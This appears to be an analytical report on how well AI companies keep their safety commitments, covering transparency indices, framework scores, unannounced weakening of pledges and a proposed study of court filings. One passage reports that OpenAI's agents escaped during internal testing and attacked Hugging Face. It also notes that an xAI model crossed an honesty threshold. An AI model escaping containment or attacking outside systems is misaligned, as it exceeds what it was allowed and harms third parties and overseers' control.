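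The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. They also saw a gap between what leaders say and what their companies do at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. At Google, for example, they contrasted Demis Hassabis's public messages about risk with the company's uncooperative record on policy. This comes close to comparing safety statements with lobbying, but it relies on the reviewers' overall impressions rather than a count of statements.

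The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but two of them had ties to Musk's case against OpenAI. Stuart Russell was Musk's expert witness, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, the advocacy group that OpenAI subpoenaed in the case. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check whether these ties affected OpenAI's result. Musk's own company received an F, so the ties did not obviously help it.

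*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score dropped by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers had made several indicators harder to meet, which accounts for some of the decline. Scores also fell because companies in some cases stopped disclosing facts they used to publish.

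In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the 16 original signatories of the Seoul summit's safety commitments, including Meta and xAI, had fallen short of them. By the end of that year, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, and six other signatories, including the French developer Mistral, had not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%.

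| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | Text of safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Character.AI | Did not sign | Not scored | Not scored |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because they measure different things. The 83% is for meeting the White House commitments, which asked for fairly modest steps, and a company could earn a point with one good document. The 33% comes from Stelling and colleagues, who compared OpenAI's written policy with what a nuclear operator would have to show. Their study checks whether a framework describes the processes they look for, but not whether those processes are well designed or followed, so a company could score well while violating its entire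 framework.

None of these studies covers Character.AI, although its chatbots led to some of the most serious lawsuits.

### Changes that companies did not announce

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it. Gallagher and others have described individual cases, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often companies disclose such changes. Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers, tracing 710 commitments from the old versions to the new ones. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the company.

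For eight of the pairs, the company had published some account of the revision. In those accounts, companies did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the improvements. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

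Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but did not for the February 2026 revision that narrowed its promise to pause. Zhu counted 86 material changes in that revision, of which Anthropic clearly identified 28 in its explanation. SB 53 would not have required more detail, because under it a developer must justify a changed framework but need not list the changes.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the Future of Life Institute's findings as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them. Zhu's count is better evidence for that view than the reviewers' grades, because anyone can check it against the texts. But the count is weakened by its reliance on Anthropic's Claude models, which did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks on a set of documents that included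 Anthropic's own policies. Zhu reviewed the disputed items, but no second person coded anything independently. Two other Claude models agreed only moderately with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change, but they also coded most changes as weakenings.

### Why silence counts as failure

Most of these scores depend on what companies disclose. A company that protects its model weights well but never says so gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected, and a company can get full marks for an excellent description of safeguards that its staff ignore. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and the Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

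Companies can have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, since doing so may help thieves. This could explain some of the zeros for weight security. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points, so the companies that scored zero did not need to withhold everything.

Companies can also raise their scores by putting effort into paperwork. Those that prepared their own reports for the transparency index did considerably better than those whose information the researchers had to collect. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study of frameworks, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third of the twelve. SaferAI disclosed this, and G42's framework may simply be good, but knowing what the assessors look for helps a company score well.

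xAI shows how far a document can be from practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among nine companies whose policies contain conditions for halting deployment. One of xAI's conditions was the honesty threshold of 50%, which its coding model exceeded a week after the policy appeared. Gallagher adds that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%.

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a company kept its promise. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher asked Google whether it had published any. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, and then that it had carried out additional ones. If it had, it met at least the literal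 terms of its promise, but nobody outside the company could confirm that the additional evaluations took place.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors verify companies' safety claims, with deep, secure access to non-public information. Gallagher objects that an auditor can honestly pass a company that follows an empty policy. In financial auditing, an independent board writes the accounting standards, but no such body exists for AI.

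### What lawsuits and inside access add to the scores

Evidence from court has made some of the scores look too generous. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for protecting children based on what it had published by December 2024. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until that September. The point was correct under the study's rules, which rewarded constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them, but it was very weak evidence of how ChatGPT would treat a suicidal 16-year-old.

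Meta also earned a point for working with child-protection groups. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later cited a $375 million jury finding against the company over children's safety. They mentioned its companion chatbots separately, so the finding may be better evidence about Meta's social networks than about its AI.

Anthropic's limits on military use are another example. The company deserves credit for setting them, but not for enforcing them. One reviewer praised its "good hard red lines", but Anthropic said in sworn evidence in the Pentagon case that it cannot see what officials ask Claude to do. In June 2026 an interviewer pressed Dario Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike on a school in Iran. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used Claude, but maintained that the use had not crossed the company's limits because a human made the final decision.

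xAI scored low on a transparency index, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reported that the company shared no information about its training data. In the same month that the index came out, xAI sued California to avoid publishing even a summary of that data, which suggests that it withheld the information deliberately.

The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a relatively good grade for risk assessment and ranked it first, largely because of its broad testing, but noted that outsiders had finished their tests only after a period of wide internal use. Weeks later, OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing and attacked Hugging Face. The reviewers had found the right gap but could not tell from public documents how serious it was. METR's later investigation established how many agents took part and what seemed to motivate them, which a score based on published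 policies could not have done.

Lawsuits can also distort a score. The reviewers marked OpenAI down for the Raine family's allegations and Google DeepMind for suits over Character.AI. No court has found that OpenAI caused Raine's death, and Google denies any role in Sewell Setzer's death. A grade that falls whenever someone files a complaint partly measures how many users a company has and how willing they are to sue.

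### The missing study of court filings

No published study appears to have systematically compared AI companies' court filings or regulatory comments with their safety statements, though some research comes close. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used software to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 potential US regulations. Their results suggest that such comments do not simply let industry control what regulators know. The study shows that researchers can process comments on this scale, but it did not test whether a company's comments matched its promises.

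George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) describes a study that compared what OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek say with what they do. The study drew on company websites, technical documents and conversations with the companies' chatbots. TUN's *Study* describes another study, on how large AI companies influence their regulators, which includes a category called "elusion of law" for disputed readings of privacy, copyright and other statutes. A company can defend a disputed reading without contradicting anything it has promised, so that category doesn't measure whether companies keep their commitments.

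*Artificial Guarantees*, a list compiled by hand by the campaign group ControlAI, compares what AI companies and their leaders say with what they do. For example, it contrasts Amodei's warnings of large-scale destruction with lobbying against AI safety standards in California. Such a list can show that inconsistencies exist but not how common they are, because it leaves out the times when a company was consistent. Any selection of famous lawsuits has the same problem.

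### How such a study could work

A researcher could begin with every federal case since July 2023 in which one of the six companies filed an answer, a motion or a brief, and add the comments the companies submitted to federal agencies. A random sample within each type of document would include routine filings that journalists ignore. Assistants who did not know the purpose of the study would pick out each statement about risk, benefit, data use or control. They would then match it with the company's most specific public commitment on the same subject, as it stood on the day of the filing. Some statements would have no match, and the study should report how many.

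Two lawyers would separately rate each pair of court argument and public commitment on a four-step scale from compatible to contradictory, using written rules set in advance. They would also record whether the company could have left the argument out, since a standard defence reveals little. Language models could help find relevant statements, but a company's own model should not be used to rate that company's.

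Most pairs would probably be compatible, which would make simple percentages of agreement misleading. Suppose that each lawyer rates 90% of the pairs compatible and that they agree on 90% of the pairs. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Here it would be 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.44. Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.667, so the lawyers would need clearer rules before continuing.

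The study would also need a comparison group, because without one, as Zhu concedes, nobody can tell whether leaving 64% of changes unclear is unusual. Drug makers would be a reasonable choice because they make public promises about safety, defend failure-to-warn suits and comment on regulations. Tobacco companies would be a poor choice because a court has found that they deceived the public for decades, so almost any industry would seem honest by comparison.

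If 20% of the AI companies' pairs and 10% of the drug makers' pairs were contradictory, the study would need about 200 pairs from each industry to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 10% and 5%, it would need more than 400 from each. In practice it would need more than these estimates, because filings from the same case or law firm tend to repeat the same arguments.
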